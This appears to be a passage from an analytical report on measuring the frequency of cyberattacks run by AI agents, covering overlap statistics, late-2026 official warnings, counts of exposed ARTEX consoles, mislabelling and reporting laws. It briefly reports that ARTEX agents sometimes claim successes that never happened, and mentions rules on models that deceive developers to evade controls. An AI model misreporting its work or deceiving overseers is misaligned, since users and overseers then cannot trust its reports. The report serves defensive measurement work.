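Suppose that list A has 40 attacks, list B has 30, and 12 are on both. List B then contains 30% of the attacks on list A. If it also contains 30% of all attacks, the total is 30 ÷ 0.3 = 100. The two lists name 58 different attacks between them, so about 42 are on neither. Because only 12 attacks are on both lists, the estimate is imprecise, and a rough 95% interval for the total is 65 to 129.

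The calculation assumes that being on one list makes an attack no more likely to be on the other. Lists compiled from the same news coverage break this assumption. Suppose there are 200 attacks, of which the press covers 100. List A includes 40% of the covered attacks and list B includes 30%, independently. The lists will contain about 40 and 30 attacks, with about 12 in common, just as before, and the estimate will again be 100. That is the number of attacks the press covered. The estimate misses the other 100 because they had no chance of appearing on either list.

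Copying between the lists lowers the estimate further. If the compilers of one list copy entries from the other and the overlap rises from 12 to 20, the estimate falls to 60.

Public incident databases are not independent of one another, because they draw on news coverage. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers help to compile, relies heavily on press reports, and the OECD's AI incident monitor finds its cases by processing news articles. Government warnings are not independent of one another either. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), refers readers to notices from the FBI, Canada, Britain, Google and Microsoft. Five agencies warning about ARTEX in the same month may all have learned of it from the same few campaigns.

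Errors can also push the estimate upwards. If analysts fail to match four of the 12 shared attacks, the overlap falls to eight and the estimate rises to 150. This is a real risk because companies give the same attacker different names. Storm-0940 is also known as CovertNetwork-1658 and ORB07, as Poireault notes in *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026). Matching is impossible if a list leaves out the victims' names, as the recent FBI and CISA notices do. Lists that cover different industries will also share few attacks, even if together they include every one.

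The most useful pair of sources would include one from each side of the attacks, such as victims' reports and records recovered from attackers' servers. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an exposed server whose operator used Claude Code and another AI tool to support an operation that scanned millions of targets. More than 900 successful exploits were confirmed from the server's logs. Investigators could directly estimate the chance of noticing, at least for that kind of attack, by asking the affected organisations whether they had already noticed.

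Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts could provide another list of attacks, but the accounts would first have to be converted into attacks, because one attacker can hold several accounts and many of the banned users only prepared files. The list would also miss attackers who ran a downloadable model.

With three lists, analysts can allow for some dependence between each pair. They still can't estimate the number of attacks that every list was bound to miss.

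### What the indicators of late 2026 measure

Several official warnings in November and December 2026 described a rise in attacks by agents. The FBI's notice of 5 December reported campaigns around the world since at least October, against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors. The notice doesn't give the number of incidents, and that number can't be inferred from the 102 internet addresses Constantin (2026) counted in it, because one campaign can use dozens (*FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*).

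Attacks with AI tools began before October, although the FBI vouched only for "at least October" in that notice. In a November alert about ARTEX, one of those tools, the FBI had traced malicious use back to at least August.

CISA wrote in an alert that it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure organisations. It did not separate attempts from break-ins, and a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected, according to Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*. Federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, whereas most companies can choose whether to, so government is probably overrepresented among the incidents CISA knows about. The alert is good evidence that such attacks are not confined to a handful of famous cases, but it can't be used to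 calculate how often they happen.

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre announced a "marked rise" since September in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). But on 3 November, Martin (2026) had reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts were not yet observing more exploitation to match the surge in newly found flaws.

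Both statements could be correct. Attacks may have risen sharply in November, or reports from September and October may have arrived late. Investigators who learned about ARTEX in October could also have recognised it in older cases. The centre published no figures that would distinguish these explanations.

The UK cyber agency does have one series with a consistent threshold, the number of "nationally significant" incidents it handles. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reported that the rate had stayed roughly steady since the previous October, though more of the incidents now came from foreign governments. A series like this could show a real increase in serious attacks, but not how many of them involved agents.

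Japan has the best numbers. Its privacy regulator requires companies to report a breach of personal data within three to five days of discovery. *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com, gives 830 reports of unauthorised access for 1–16 October, compared with fewer than 200 in each month from April to June. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September. The daily rate rose about fivefold, from 10 in September to 52 in early October. The reporting duty did not change over this period, so these figures are strong evidence that something increased.

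The increase in reports may not reflect an equal increase in attacks. Each affected company files its own report, so one attack on a shared supplier can produce many. If, hypothetically, 500 of the 830 reports had come from customers of a single supplier, the daily rate of all other reports would only have doubled. News of the first large breaches may also have led other companies to check their systems and discover older intrusions. On the other hand, the count excludes financial and telecommunications companies, which are obvious targets. Nobody has established how many of the attacks involved AI.

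MM Research Institute counted 237 breaches in November, or about eight a day, which is less than a sixth of the regulator's rate for early October. The institute and the regulator are probably counting different things, though attacks could have fallen that quickly.

### Counting ARTEX consoles

Another indicator comes from the attackers' side. Users control ARTEX through a web page, called a console, which many leave visible to the internet. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 1,465 computers with a visible console in early November. Poireault reports that about 650 were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, which leaves roughly 815 that looked distinct.

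The security company Intezer published a later count of 8,427 consoles, covering 1 June to 24 November. ARTEX's developer removed the code from GitHub on 8 October, but copies spread, and 7,596 of the consoles first appeared after that date. The number of new consoles rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week. Intezer's total is much higher than Censys's mainly because it includes every console seen over nearly six months. About 4,200 consoles were online in the final week.

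Intezer counted internet addresses, so a console that moves to a new server counts twice. The median console stayed reachable for eight days, and someone who moved a console that often between the removal and 24 November would be counted about six times. Many consoles also belong to researchers and to red teams, specialists whom companies hire to attack their systems. But attackers who hide their consoles aren't counted at all, and they may be more capable.

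Censys tried to identify who operated the consoles by looking at what else ran on the same computers. On 155 of the 1,465 computers, it found at least one other item that it classes as a threat. Some of these may belong to researchers, because Censys's list of threats includes other AI tools for penetration testing, which researchers also use. Thirty-two computers had publicly accessible folders containing tools for various stages of an attack, which is stronger evidence of an attacker but not proof.

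Dividing the three ARTEX campaigns that Poireault lists by the 815 consoles does not give the share of campaigns that become public, because some consoles have never been used in an attack and a single one can be used against hundreds of organisations. The counts are reliable evidence that the tool has spread quickly, which makes more attacks likely, and that removing the original did not stop the spread.

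### Ordinary attacks labelled as AI

Some attacks are wrongly counted as AI attacks. Security companies have a reason to emphasise AI because they sell protection against it, and reporters know that it attracts readers. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reported that 87% of security professionals were seeing more AI-driven threats. The figure measures what professionals believe, and most victims have no reliable way to tell whether an agent attacked them.

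An article can present the same claim as a fact in one place and a guess in another. *Double Trouble* opens by describing Japan's breaches as "many powered by AI tools", but later says only that many "are thought to be" the work of such tools. Events that are not attacks can also be counted as attacks. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, recalls that officials attributed most of a run of technology outages in the United States in November 2026 to technical problems. A list of attacks compiled from that month's headlines would probably include some of those outages.

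The label "AI-assisted" can mislead even when it is correct, because it covers both an attacker who asked a chatbot for help with one file and one who launched hundreds of agents. The attackers' own records also contain exaggerations. Check Point, a security company, found that ARTEX's agents sometimes report successes that never happened.

Missed cases and false labels can partly cancel out:

cases labelled as AI = agent attacks × share recognised + ordinary attacks × share mislabelled

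Suppose companies disclose 1,000 attacks, of which AI agents carried out 100. Investigators recognise 30 of those and wrongly attribute 5% of the other 900 to AI, which is 45. The public count of AI attacks is then 75, which is fairly close to the true 100, although 60% of the attacks labelled as AI are mislabelled. If excitement about AI doubles the share mislabelled to 10%, the count rises to 120, and newspapers could report a 60% increase in AI attacks even though only the labelling had changed.

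Analysts who know both error rates can work backwards to the true share:

true share = (labelled share − share mislabelled) ÷ (share recognised − share mislabelled)

In the original example this gives (0.075 − 0.05) ÷ (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.10, which is correct. But the result is very sensitive to the assumed rate of mislabelling. If the analysts believed that investigators mislabelled 4% of ordinary attacks instead of 5%, they would estimate 135 agent attacks, and at 6% they would estimate 63. When agent attacks are a small minority, mislabelling a small share of ordinary attacks affects the count as much as missing a large share of agent attacks.

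### What companies have to report

Reporting laws could replace much of this guesswork. Most of them date from before attacks by agents were common, and their forms reflect that.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Automation | Links to other victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rules | Companies listed in the US | Four business days after judging an incident material | Not asked | Not asked |
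| US critical infrastructure law of 2022 | Infrastructure companies, once CISA's final rule is in force | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | Attacker's methods, with no separate question on AI in the draft rule | Covers break-ins through suppliers |
| EU NIS2 directive | Larger organisations in important sectors | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report in a month | Not asked | Effects in other countries |
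| EU financial rules (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Four hours after classing an incident as major, and at most 24 after discovery | Not asked | Whether it began at a supplier or another financial firm |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Without undue delay | Concerns only AI | No standard field |
| California breach law | Businesses holding residents' data | 30 days to tell the people affected | Not asked | Not asked |
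| California frontier AI law | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Concerns only AI | Not asked |

The European financial rules come closest to requiring firms to report a chain. If the insurer in the invented case were in the EU, it would have to state whether the incident began at another company, and it could select "supply-chain attack" as a technique. The supplier, which is not a financial firm, would report under different rules or not at all, and no shared case number would link any report it made to the insurer's.

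Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required makers of software and connected devices to report flaws that attackers are exploiting in their products. One such report could explain hundreds of separate break-ins. The reporting requirement took effect nine days too late to cover the PaperCut campaign.

The laws on AI developers cover the relevant technology but set a high threshold for harm. Under California's law, most reportable incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the attack on Hugging Face is reportable under these rules. A criminal's theft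 of 600,000 card numbers with freely available agents almost certainly isn't. The state keeps individual reports confidential and is due to publish anonymised summaries every year from January 2027.

Victims in the United States can also report voluntarily to the FBI. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, described streamlined reporting as one aim of its new Countershift programme. More reports would help investigators, but they would also make attacks appear to rise unless the FBI published how many reports of every kind it received.

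### What data would give a usable rate

Adding a few questions to existing forms would make a large difference. Regulators could ask whether an agent seems to have chosen the attacker's actions, and on what evidence, so that analysts can separate confirmed cases from suspected ones. They could also ask whether the attacker arrived through another organisation and gained access to others. If victims of the same campaign could share a case number, analysts could count campaigns and organisations separately.

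Forms cannot capture attacks that nobody noticed. To find those, investigators would have to examine a random sample of organisations, including ones that had reported nothing. If they checked a year of logs at 500 randomly chosen companies and found break-ins by agents at five, the estimated yearly rate would be 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 2.3%. If they found none, the upper limit would be about 0.7%. Either result would be more useful than even a large number of press reports, because the investigators would know how many companies they had checked.

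A sample of this size would not work for serial chains, which are probably much rarer. If one company in 10,000 suffered one each year, investigators would have a 95% chance of finding none among 500. They could start instead from known break-ins at suppliers, contact each supplier's customers, and record how often the attacker had gone further:

chains per year = supplier break-ins per year × share that lead to a customer

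Investigators could reasonably begin with Japan's 52 breaches at service providers in November, but they would have to move quickly because many companies delete their logs after 90 days.
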